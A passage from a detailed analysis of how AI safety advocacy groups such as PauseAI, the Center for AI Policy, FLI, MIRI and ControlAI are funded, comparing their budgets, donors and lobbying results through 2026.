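Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some lobbying, and it put millions into ARI in the same period, partly through its own 501(c)(4), which also paid for advocacy on subjects unrelated to AI. But it applied a higher standard to lobbying than to research. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records $11.5 million for a think tank in April 2025, when the Center was running out of money. That was enough to cover the Center's minimum budget for seven years. Tax law explains part of this difference, since a foundation can support a think tank far more easily than a lobbying group. It does not explain why a donor who can legally fund both would value an established think tank so much more than a small lobbying group.

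Some commenters on Green-Lowe's appeal suspected a conflict of interest, because several large donors had stakes in AI companies or close personal ties to people who did. They did not claim to know that this had affected the decision. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, since he was an early investor in Anthropic and still paid for the Center's grants. Another commenter, who worked in government relations, said that hostile press coverage linking AI safety groups to their funders had made prominent donors more nervous about supporting federal policy work.

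The remaining possible explanations are competence and moderation, and the two groups differed in both. ARI had a former congressman and a senator's former chief of staff, and Open Philanthropy backed it before it had much of a record. The Center's founders were new to politics, and its later hires never quite repaired the first impression. The reasons Open Philanthropy gave in its email were about competence. It criticised the Center's political skill but praised its policy thinking, and it did not object to the licensing law.

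An unstated preference for moderate demands can still affect such a judgement. Green-Lowe said one major donor measured impact by asking how much good a law would do and how close it had come to passing. Suppose a year of lobbying raises a modest bill's chance of passing from 40% to 42%, while the same effort raises a licensing law's chance from 1% to 1.1%. The modest bill's gain is 20 times as large, so the licensing law has to do more than 20 times as much good to be the better project. Green-Lowe believed that it would, because he thought voluntary standards did almost nothing to prevent extinction. A funder who was unsure how dangerous AI was would find that much harder to accept.

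Green-Lowe reasoned the same way when he declined to campaign for a ban on superintelligence. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could enforce it. But he wrote that when the Center's staff raised a ban or a pause with congressional aides, they got blank stares and the meeting soon ended, whereas when they talked about mandatory audits, they were invited back. He and ARI both pursued less ambitious policies for a better chance of success, but to different degrees.

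Comparing the two groups cannot show whether funders were responding to competence or to moderation, because no group combined ARI's connections with the Center's demands. After the Center closed, Williams knew of no advocacy group that was still developing a law as ambitious as its model bill. Several people told him they would be excited to see a successor, and he compiled the Center's internal documents to help anyone who wanted to start one. If the same funders turn down an experienced team that asks for a licensing law, there will be a much stronger case that they are biased towards moderation.

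## PauseAI and other protest and grassroots groups

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it could not raise the roughly $1.6 million it needed for a year's work. Protest groups have never had that much. PauseAI, the best known of them, has branches in more than 15 countries but spent less than $600,000 between its start in 2023 and mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, started PauseAI as an online chat group, and volunteers later set up national branches. A Dutch foundation has handled its money since February 2024. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, its board members are unpaid and gifts to it are tax-deductible in the Netherlands. PauseAI wants a binding international treaty to stop the development of more powerful general-purpose AI until someone knows how to control it. Its volunteers march, hand out leaflets, write to legislators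 and train one another at conferences called PauseCons. A loose group of about twenty people steered PauseAI until December 2025, when a small paid team led by Maxime Fournes took over. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years as a volunteer, mostly building the French branch.

PauseAI US is a separate legal entity, partly because it lobbies and has to follow American rules. Its founder and head is Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who once worked at Rethink Priorities. In late 2024 it had three full-time staff, including Elmore and a lobbyist in Washington. On the Manifund fundraising page *PauseAI US*, a donor asked her whether to support her organisation or the global group. She admitted her bias but recommended her own, because the global group had no full-time employees and put volunteers in senior roles. Meindertsma wanted to pay volunteers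 stipends, whereas she wanted to hire staff who would direct volunteers towards protests and lobbying.

StopAI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent ban on AI that could match or outdo people at most work. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

Humans in Control (2026), a newer American group, wants to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 presidential election. Its organisers talk to people about jobs, data centers and child safety as well as loss of control. Vael Gates founded the group in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over in August. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit their own teams, especially in states that vote early in the primaries. The group's long-term goal, close to PauseAI's, is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

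Humans First, a political advocacy group, also begins with present-day harms. Alex McCoy, who runs its outreach to the left, told the news site Transformer for its article *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He thinks warnings of extinction will not bring out hundreds of people.

### Budgets

The table gives the best available figures. It includes Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support and every grant is public.

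| Group | Period | Amount | Main known sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (global) | 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $600,000 in total | Gifts and grants |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | About $249,000 spent | Individual gifts and early grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| PauseAI US | 2025, planned | $292,000 to $299,000 | $100,000 from a Manifund appeal |
| PauseAI UK | Spring 2026 | About £100,000 a year | PauseAI (global), until June 2026 |
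| Humans in Control, student programme only | 2026–27 school year | $25,000 to $75,000 sought | Manifund appeal |

These amounts do not all measure the same thing. The global total is PauseAI's own figure and includes the British spending. The foundation's first accounting period ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, so it has no separate accounts for 2024 and 2025. Reliable figures for StopAI and Humans First are hard to find, and Humans in Control shares its full budget only with prospective donors.

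The American figure for 2024 comes from the group's tax return, as republished by Siviq. PauseAI US spent $206,554 on salaries and benefits and $42,541 on other expenses. It started the year with nothing and ended it with net assets of $39,224. If it gave no grants to others, its income was therefore

$206,554 + $42,541 + $39,224 = $288,319.

Together the global and American organisations were spending roughly half a million dollars a year. Williams, the former Center for AI Policy fellow, estimated total AI safety spending at about $800 million a year, which would make the two groups' share about 0.06%.

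### Small gifts and one bitcoin

Elmore began by organising alone. When PauseAI US competed for votes in an online donation contest, she recalled that she could leave her job because individual donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. She could not yet offer a tax deduction, but these donors did not need one. She also argued that small gifts mattered more to her than to an established fund, because many charitable funders exclude political groups.

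In 2024 she expected more from institutions. Several of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators, who can approve small grants on their own, backed her group, but the main panel of Recommenders then gave it nothing. This partly explains why no PauseAI group appears in the fund's published lists, even though the American one had applied and found supporters. The panel may still have seen some value in the group, because the fund subtracts early grants from whatever the Recommenders award, but no Recommender can have been enthusiastic enough to add to the early money.

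The refusal left PauseAI US with money only to the end of the year. In November, PauseAI US (2024) asked the public for $150,000 to keep going until mid-2025. It raised $100,000 from twelve gifts through Manifund, including $90,000 from one donor. At the planned rate of spending, the total was enough for four more months, while the other eleven gifts alone would have covered about twelve days.

That donor gave one bitcoin, which avoided British capital gains tax and made the gift about a third larger. The donor thought only a global moratorium offered much hope of surviving the next five to ten years, saw no point in being rich when the world ends, and was disappointed that the big funders still concentrated on technical safety. They planned a similar gift to the global group.

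A patron like this can save a group that a panel has turned down, but groups can't count on finding one. Another individual, the volunteer Didier Coeurnelle, proposed PauseAI's February 2026 conference in Brussels and helped pay for it.

Other money comes in much smaller amounts. One PauseAI Christmas appeal sought €21,000 to pay ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, with other donors matching the gifts. An older, undated PauseAI funding plan lists more than €40,000 spent on small grants to volunteers' projects, as well as free advertising from Google worth $10,000 a month. At its full value, the advertising would be worth $120,000 a year, more than half of PauseAI's average annual spending. PauseAI's members have marched on the offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI company.

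### Manifund and other quick funders

Austin Chen founded Manifund in 2023. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, which tracks who pays for work on AI risk, estimates that Manifund moved about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000 per grant, compared with nearly $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. Manifund can pay within days, and some of its money goes through "regrantors", who each have a budget they can give out without anyone else's approval.

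A few other funders work at a similar speed or scale. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps and has raised about $30 million over three years. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, started making quick grants in 2026 and planned to expand them to $4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, a size that would suit a protest group, but it was reorganising in 2026 and warned of delays.

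At least one small fund is dedicated to raising awareness. In 2025 it invited applications every four months from people campaigning for a pause or warning of catastrophic AI risks. It sought video makers with an audience and organisers who could repeatedly draw crowds, and it based the size of each grant on the applicant's record. This helps groups that can already show turnout and press coverage, but does little for new groups that need money to find their first members.

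PauseAI US stopped using Manifund when it gained its own charity status and no longer needed another organisation to process its donations. It later said it would not work with Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

By then PauseAI US had found a larger donor. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement. That is about two-thirds of the budget Elmore had planned for 2025, so the group again depended heavily on one donor.

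### A student programme for $75,000

The sums are small. In 2026, for example, Humans in Control asked on Manifund for at least $25,000, and ideally $75,000, to start chapters on college campuses, beginning with the University of Virginia.

| Item | Minimum | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to campus chapters | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Training and gatherings | $8,000 | $25,000 |
| Travel | $3,000 | $8,000 |
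| Materials and software | $2,500 | $7,000 |
| Evaluation | None | $4,000 |
| Administration (with a reserve in the ideal budget) | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The smaller budget would support about four chapters at $6,250 each, and the larger one up to ten at $7,500 each. Training and gatherings account for $500 of the increase per chapter, and evaluation for $400. Student leaders would be unpaid, and existing staff would supervise them at no cost to the programme. The average Coefficient Giving grant in 2025 was more than twenty times the larger budget.

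All the money from the appeal would go to the group's charity arm, which, unlike most charities, has opted into numerical limits on lobbying spending. Tax law therefore allows students to urge their representatives to support a bill, provided the charity stays under its limit. The group's 501(c)(4) arm handles work aimed at candidates.

Humans in Control would measure its success by counting volunteers, trained leaders, chapters and contacts with representatives, and would move the money elsewhere if the first campuses failed. Organisers can make these counts within a school year, but a donor could not tell from them whether a candidate had changed position.

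### Why funders have kept their distance

Large funders have said little publicly about protest, so the only evidence of their reasons is scattered remarks by staff and advisers and what happened to the applicants they refused.

The Open Philanthropy policy staffer who was unsure about PauseAI objected that demanding a pause might put off the experts whom officials trust. The same staffer thought well of the protest most like inside-track policy work, in which activists handed Meta employees copies of an academic paper, because it might start a useful discussion inside the company.

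PauseAI's leaders reply that a movement needs one clear demand, not a list of careful options. They would support a better policy if one appeared. But the details of a pause matter to funders deciding whether to help bring one about, and PauseAI UK mostly leaves the drafting of treaties and enforcement rules to MIRI. The global group planned to hire a policy director to make its demands more rigorous, but only if its income reached about $1 million a year. Some of the vagueness that puts funders off therefore results from a lack of money.

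Reputation is a more serious problem, because an open movement cannot choose who joins. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, Transformer reported, had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Anyone could join the server, so the messages are weak evidence about the organisation. But a donor like Moskovitz, who expected critics to blame him for whatever his grantees did, would still want to avoid such a link.

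The Center for AI Safety had already acted on this risk when it parted with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had spread of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

The two PauseAI organisations also share a name, so each can damage the other. When the global group appealed for money in mid-2026, one critic objected that nobody could judge it without knowing what the American group had done, and asked for a fuller account of their shared history. A staff member promised one later. According to the tax return, Meindertsma was secretary of the American board in 2024, so the two groups were closer that year than their description as distinct organisations suggests.

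A charity that organises law-breaking can lose its tax exemption, and switching to a 501(c)(4) does not remove that risk. In 1975 the IRS refused both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) status to an antiwar group whose main activity was holding demonstrations at which it urged people to break local ordinances. A foundation would therefore find StopAI's civil disobedience very hard to support, even if it agreed with the cause. PauseAI's leaders treat violent or illegal factions as a threat to the movement. Every member signs a code of conduct, and the global group can withdraw a branch's right to use the name.

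Organisers also argue that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because they give frightened people something useful to do. Transformer supported this with a comparison to climate activism, which grew into a global movement without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. The comparison is not decisive, because some people believe AI will kill everyone within a few years, and that may put more pressure on an unstable person than a slower danger does.

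### Backlash and drift

Other critics fear that even a successful popular movement would do harm. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a badly run movement could ruin the field's best assets, which he said were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He also expected a movement that took up everyone's complaints to drop extinction risk, because the policies that attract popular support, such as a halt to building data centers, are not necessarily good.

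McCoy called this attitude a kind of "anti-politics". He argued that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that whichever constituencies have organised will shape the result. In the poll that the article cites, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This supports both McCoy's case for seeking allies who care about other things and Leicht's expectation that those allies will bargain the issue away.

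The groups handle this problem differently. PauseAI UK concentrates on future systems and relies on its name to keep its demand fixed. Humans in Control accepts a wider range of concerns and tries to prevent drift through training and agreed messages, though it lists volunteers backing the wrong policies among the ways it might fail. Elmore's members include artists worried about copyright and actors worried about digital copies of themselves. She argues that they don't have to agree on the danger, because not building more powerful systems would help with all of it. She is probably right about a full pause, but a coalition like this would come under strain if Congress offered its members something less, such as a copyright law.

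When a donor asked PauseAI US whether public advocacy would make AI a partisan issue, Elmore answered that her group was bipartisan and would do the same work whoever held office. Asked whether Trump's return would make lobbying for a pause harder, she replied, "Messaging getting harder is not a reason to leave." She thought the AI safety community was too quick to abandon any cause that involved working against an opponent. She also argued that a blunt demand makes moderate proposals look safer, an effect that researchers have tested in other movements. She gave reasons to lobby under hostile conditions but didn't address the possibility that lobbying badly could make those conditions worse.

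*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) rebuts the fear of polarisation more directly. It argues that a partisan who adopts a popular position gains support without harming the position. Trump, for example, retreated on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism because voters disliked them. The fact that a donor also funds the other side does not usually lead groups to refuse the money. However, the argument holds only for issues that voters already care about, and a donor might reasonably doubt that AI was one of them.

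Elmore also believed that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, left grant decisions to others because of this conflict of interest. She thought that those others might favour the industry more than they realised. Another participant in the discussion replied that Tallinn's reasons for delegating were mostly unrelated. Tallinn did pay for the Speculation Grants that Elmore's group received, so his investments did not completely prevent him from funding it. Humans in Control accepts gifts from AI companies' employees but not from their founders or top executives.

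### What the money bought

On a budget of about £100,000 a year, PauseAI UK got more than 60 British politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. It also helped arrange a parliamentary debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches. In February 2026 it co-organised a march of about 300 people in London, the largest protest yet devoted to the risks of AI. The German branch briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures on a call for limits on AI. Eight members of the European Parliament attended a PauseAI conference held there, where Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, gave the keynote.

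These are good results for such small budgets, but they mostly measure access and attention. The British group's best evidence of influence is that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute pre-release access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google had not done this for the earlier model that prompted the complaint. The letter may have helped, but the institute and the press had also been pressing Google.

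PauseAI US claims credit for more than a thousand calls from voters to their representatives, 500 of them against a federal ban on state AI laws. Those 500 calls average less than one for each of the 535 members of Congress. Callers can achieve more by concentrating on a few undecided members, but the group was recording calls on an online form and asking for donations to buy campaign software.

Its lobbyist, Felix De Simone, met with 16 congressional offices in about three months in 2024 and planned to reach more than 50 others in the next six months. He found offices more open than he had expected to the idea that people could lose control of AI, and "occasionally" to a pause. The Center for AI Policy's staff had found that bringing up a pause quickly ended meetings. Both accounts suggest that aides are much more willing to hear about the risks of AI than about a pause.

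Lack of staff has limited growth more than lack of interest. In mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer with PauseAI, more than organisers across the network could take in. The French branch, with more than 100 paying members and its own payroll, was the first to support itself. PauseAI's global leaders needed $300,000 a year to keep the executive team running. With $1 million they would add regional organisers, a fundraiser and branches in Asia, where PauseAI has no organised presence. They would buy advertising only if they had about $3.5 million. Fournes was more than 80% confident that ten times the funding would produce a large and effective movement within two years. But the Center for AI Policy hired too fast after a much smaller funding increase, and PauseAI's new structure was only six months old.

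The British group's hopes rest on a rough estimate that attendance at its protests doubles every seven months. Its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people in early 2025, and about half of the 300 marchers in 2026 came with a partner group, Pull the Plug. PauseAI's own turnout therefore tripled to about 150 in less than a year, which fits the estimate, though it is a trend drawn from very few events. The group imagines a march of a million people. At that pace, growing from 300 to a million would take

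log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 300) × 7 months ≈ 82 months,

or nearly seven years. The group does not expect growth alone to get it there and is counting on an AI disaster to bring people out suddenly.

### Autumn 2026

Public concern about AI rose quickly in 2026. In late November, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but did not yet consider the issue extremely important. He urged readers to call and visit their representatives. Such concern ought to help protest groups, which work by turning widespread worry into visible pressure.

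There is little sign that it had yet brought them money. On the same day, Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, described grassroots groups as "very underfunded", both as charities and as 501(c)(4)s, and argued that money would be useful within weeks, not months. Moving money and turning it into organised volunteers both take time, and Gates thought the chance to slow AI down would probably be short. Gates added that a chronic shortage of money makes groups timid when they could be ambitious.

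The roundup is more useful as a guide to what the groups wanted than as an audit, because the groups wrote most of the entries about themselves and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates, who assembled it with an anonymous co-author, had founded Humans in Control. Gates called grassroots work arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety, meaning that another dollar would do more good there. The low budgets show that grassroots work received very little compared with research, but they cannot establish that claim.

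The groups' own appeals also suggest that they were short of money in 2026. PauseAI UK's funding from the global organisation was due to end in June 2026, and its appeal had raised about £5,000 by then, enough for two and a half weeks. The global group had enough money to last only until October. Any surge in gifts that autumn would not appear in annual accounts until 2027, so it is too early to rule one out.

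The new concern led people to start organisations as well as to donate. In November the researcher Katja Grace started Firebell, whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it by talking to relatives or ringing bells every evening. Grace published the plan in *Memo* and asked for comments and members (Grace 2026). A group like that can start with almost no money, but PauseAI, which began as a chat group, needed hundreds of thousands of dollars within three years to keep its volunteers organised.

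Some campaigners want donors to build up protest groups before any crash in AI companies' share prices, so that organisers can press their demands while the companies are weak. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash would shrink the donors' wealth too, and groups that waited until then to ask for money would be too late.

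## The Future of Life Institute, MIRI and ControlAI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than 75 times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years. Nearly all of that money seems to have come from one gift in 2021. MIRI and ControlAI had far less, but both campaigned publicly for strict limits on AI, and no protest group could have afforded their campaigns. Nothing suggests that any of the three needed Open Philanthropy's approval to campaign.

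### Buterin's gift

FLI began in 2014, and Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it a large holding of Shiba Inu tokens, a joke currency. According to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*, the token's developers had sent him the coins as a marketing tactic. He split what remained between FLI and CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid fund.

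Buterin expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million, because he thought there were too few buyers to absorb a large sale. He says FLI raised roughly $500 million, according to *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, a summary of a report by the cryptocurrency news site The Block. FLI confirms the gift but not the amount. Its donor page, *Finances*, describes a "major unconditional contribution", part of which serves as an endowment.

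The money now reaches FLI through the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with FLI's executive director on its board. (Lightcone Infrastructure is a different organisation.) FLI's audited *Financial Statements* record $45.2 million from the foundation in 2025 and $36,821 from all other donors. FLI says that funds working as an endowment cover its costs, so the foundation probably holds what is left of Buterin's gift. The accounts don't cover the foundation, so it is unclear how much is left. FLI itself ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, less than five weeks' spending, so its balance sheet alone would make it look as fragile as Americans for Responsible Innovation.

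The full $500 million would have lasted nearly 11 years at FLI's 2025 spending rate, not counting investment returns. FLI had already drawn on the gift before 2025, so the real figure may be lower.

| FLI's spending | 2024 (unaudited) | 2025 (audited) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | About $8.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Media and outreach | About $1.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Staff | About $3.4 million | $5.0 million |
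| Everything else | About $3.4 million | $8.7 million |
| Total | About $17 million | $46.2 million |

The 2024 amounts are approximate because they come from percentages in an earlier version of the *Finances* page. Media spending and grants both roughly tripled in a year. Some of the media money presumably paid for the campaign to prohibit superintelligence, but the accounts don't break down costs by campaign. The campaign included a statement signed by Steve Bannon, among others, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

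FLI gave more than half its budget to other organisations. Its grants equalled over three-quarters of the total that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. The accounts don't list recipients, so they don't show how much went to campaigners. Williams, the former Center for AI Policy fellow, reported that Encode had received a fairly large grant from FLI. FLI's $200,000 for PauseAI US equals less than 1% of what FLI gave away in 2025.

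Buterin had expected FLI to follow a research programme, and he now describes himself as no longer closely aligned with it. According to Particle.news, he objects that large, well-funded lobbying can produce fragile or authoritarian outcomes, such as a ban on open-source AI. His gift was unconditional, however, and FLI says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its five directors, including Jaan Tallinn, make them.

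FLI also refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build human-level AI. That now includes Musk's own AI company.

### MIRI changed direction on its savings

From 2000 until about 2022, MIRI mainly did technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It then turned to warning people that nobody should build it yet. In 2025 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller.

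The change is plain in MIRI's *Financial Statements*:

| MIRI's spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Outreach | $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Management and fundraising | $1.5 million | $2.1 million |
| Total | $6.5 million | $7.7 million |

Even this understates the shift, because MIRI counts most of its policy work, including a draft treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, as research. Total spending rose only 18%, so MIRI paid for its campaign largely by cutting other work.

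MIRI did not need any funder's agreement to begin its new strategy. In 2024, contributions and grants brought in $596,000, about 9% of what it spent. Most of the rest came from reserves built up from large gifts in 2020 and 2021. MIRI had planned a fundraiser for 2024, then found that it still had enough money for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Open Philanthropy among its largest past donors, along with Buterin, Tallinn and two anonymous Ethereum investors.

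The book brought MIRI $377,593 in sales and royalties in 2025, but MIRI (2025) wrote that producing and promoting it had cost far more. The accounts don't separate those costs, but advertising alone rose from $250 in 2024 to $350,309 in 2025, and total outreach spending rose by $2.05 million. If the book accounted for the entire increase in outreach spending, it cost more than five times what it earned. This estimate is rough because outreach spending also covered other things and existing staff also worked on the book.

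MIRI justifies the expense by saying that the authors' interviews reached millions of people and that several members of Congress called the book valuable to their thinking. Nobody outside MIRI can check the claim about Congress, and MIRI thought it too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

By late 2025 MIRI's reserves were shrinking, and it held its first fundraiser in six years. It wanted two years' spending, or $16 million, in the bank and expected to end the year with $10 million, so it asked for $6 million, including $1.6 million from Tallinn's fund that depended on matching gifts. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, almost a third of it on the last day of the year, and the match brought the total to $3.4 million. This was MIRI's best fundraiser ever, but the donors' $1.8 million would cover less than three months of its planned $8 million budget for 2026.

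Then two people gave seven times as much as the 350. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million soon afterwards. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, which is about right if the starting point is the $10 million it had expected to have without a fundraiser:

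$10 million + $3.4 million + $2.9 million + $10 million = $26.3 million

or more than three years of the 2026 budget.

Moskovitz's gift is surprising because Good Ventures had withdrawn in 2024 from the community around LessWrong, where MIRI has deep roots. MIRI credits the money to him personally and does not mention Coefficient Giving, so the gift is not evidence of how his advisers rate public campaigning. It is still the clearest sign that he will pay for some public campaigning. The gift came after the book had succeeded, when MIRI was a much safer choice than when it changed direction.

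### How ControlAI combines briefing and campaigning

ControlAI started in October 2023 and ran three campaigns in quick succession, one of them against deepfakes. Since the end of 2024 it has worked only on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, brief them privately and ask them to sign a public statement. They then encourage signatories to speak about the risk in parliament or the press, and eventually to support a bill.

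ControlAI's staff count how many legislators move from each step to the next, as a sales team would. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), an appeal to large donors, ControlAI argues that clear numbers let even a recent graduate improve the results. Its only staff member in Canada, who had no policy experience, briefed 89 legislators in about half a year.

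ControlAI also campaigns publicly by buying advertisements, working with video makers and giving supporters an online tool for writing to their representatives. More than 30,000 people have used the tool to send over 200,000 messages, most of them in the United States.

In Britain, nearly all the politicians who were persuaded to sign seem to have been persuaded by private briefings. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that almost half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the paper estimates produced five to ten signatures, at most 8% of the total. Public pressure may still help later, when signatories have to do something harder than sign.

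### The latest count

ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, split almost equally, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The latest figure, from ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, in August 2026, is "over 125". *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a similar number in July. More than 30 Canadian legislators support a separate campaign there.

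ControlAI is gaining supporters more slowly. ControlAI (2026) reported more than 110 supporters after about fourteen months, or roughly eight a month. It added about 15 in the next three months and has announced few or none since. The most willing legislators may already have signed, or the staff may have turned to other work.

A signature also commits a politician to less than ControlAI wants. Signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban. A better test came when ControlAI drafted a bill against superintelligence and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported in September that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham,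 to back it. That is about three-quarters of the number of Westminster signatories in May, a good result for a much harder request. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

Is 125 a lot? lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. They declared a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Their figures give ControlAI 94 legislators a year, against 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also asks politicians to back a specific position. But that comparison mixes MPs with peers and members of smaller legislatures. Counting only MPs, the rates are

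ControlAI: 46 MPs ÷ 16 months × 12 = about 35 a year

Zero Hour: 192 MPs ÷ 5.5 years = about 35 a year

while the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year. ControlAI still did well, given that it had no contacts in Parliament and an issue few MPs had heard of, whereas Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. "Among the fastest" is fair for all legislators and too generous for MPs alone.

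ControlAI has made less progress with ministers. According to the same comparison, ministers had 530 meetings about AI with industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Who pays for ControlAI

ControlAI does not publish its donors or its budget. It is a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a nonprofit without charity status in Britain. It has no way of accepting small donations and asks individuals to get in touch only if they are considering giving $100,000 or more, so it depends on wealthy donors.

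Tallinn may be one of ControlAI's funders. Particle.news' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI* names him as a backer, but it is a digest of other outlets' reporting and weak evidence that he funds the group. ControlAI is not in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list, though Tallinn also gives outside that fund.

Its size allows a guess at the cost. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, about three of them briefing British politicians. It puts its American audience at about 200 million views of advertisements and other material, and it uses $9 per thousand views as a typical YouTube price. Fifteen people at an assumed $100,000 each, with every view paid for, would cost

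$1.5 million + $1.8 million = $3.3 million.

Some of those views were free, so the estimate overstates what was spent on them, but it also omits offices, lawyers and payments to video makers. The true figure is probably a few million dollars a year.

In 2026 ControlAI asked for much more, estimating that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million a year about 30%. It admits these estimates are mostly gut feeling, and one commenter asked what forecasting record would justify them. Even taken at face value, they imply steeply falling returns. The first $50 million a year adds ten percentage points, and each further $50 million adds a little over two on average.

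FLI's spending in 2025 was already close to the $50 million in ControlAI's estimate, and it did not bring a ban. That doesn't test the estimate, since FLI gave most of its money away and spent $5.8 million on media, whereas ControlAI would spend $16 million on advertising alone.

### How much the patron explains

The Center for AI Policy makes the best comparison, because it also briefed legislators about strict AI laws but lost its donors in 2025. Its record of getting meetings was not obviously worse than ControlAI's. By lgonza's count, ControlAI reached more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months with 1.2 staff, and the Center held 406 meetings in under two years with two lobbyists:

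ControlAI: 90 ÷ (1.2 × 9) = 8.3 offices per person per month

Center for AI Policy: 406 ÷ (2 × 24) = 8.5 meetings per person per month.

The two groups counted different things, and the Center's other staff may have attended some of its meetings. Still, access can't explain why one group closed and the other grew.

Donors choose whom to support, which complicates comparisons like this. If they judge well, the groups they fund will be the abler ones, and money will look more important than it is. Buterin's gift mostly avoids this problem. He chose FLI, but he meant to give it $10 million to $25 million, and it received $500 million only through an accident of the market. He would probably have refused to pay for the advocacy FLI did next, which reached its present scale because he had no power to stop it.

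FLI's case also shows that having money is not enough to prompt a group to spend it. FLI had its windfall from 2021 but spent only about $17 million in 2024, then nearly tripled its budget in 2025. The timing of the increase most likely depended on its leaders' view of how close dangerous AI had come.

Timing probably helped ControlAI too. Talk of a ban had cut the Center's meetings short, but since mid-2025 ControlAI has briefed members of Congress and their staff more than 100 times while openly asking for a worldwide ban. Its staff may be better at making the request, or aides may have become more willing to hear it, as MIRI found in its own conversations over the same year. Neither explanation is certain, because attendance doesn't show how the meetings went.

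Ability mattered most in MIRI's case. Few organisations have authors who can put a book about extinction on the bestseller list, and ControlAI points out in its own appeal that MIRI couldn't repeat that success just by spending more. But MIRI could pay to promote the book before anyone knew whether it would sell only because it had savings. Its public fundraiser afterwards raised 41% of what it had hoped to get from donors. A group without savings would have had to hold the fundraiser first, without a bestseller to show donors.

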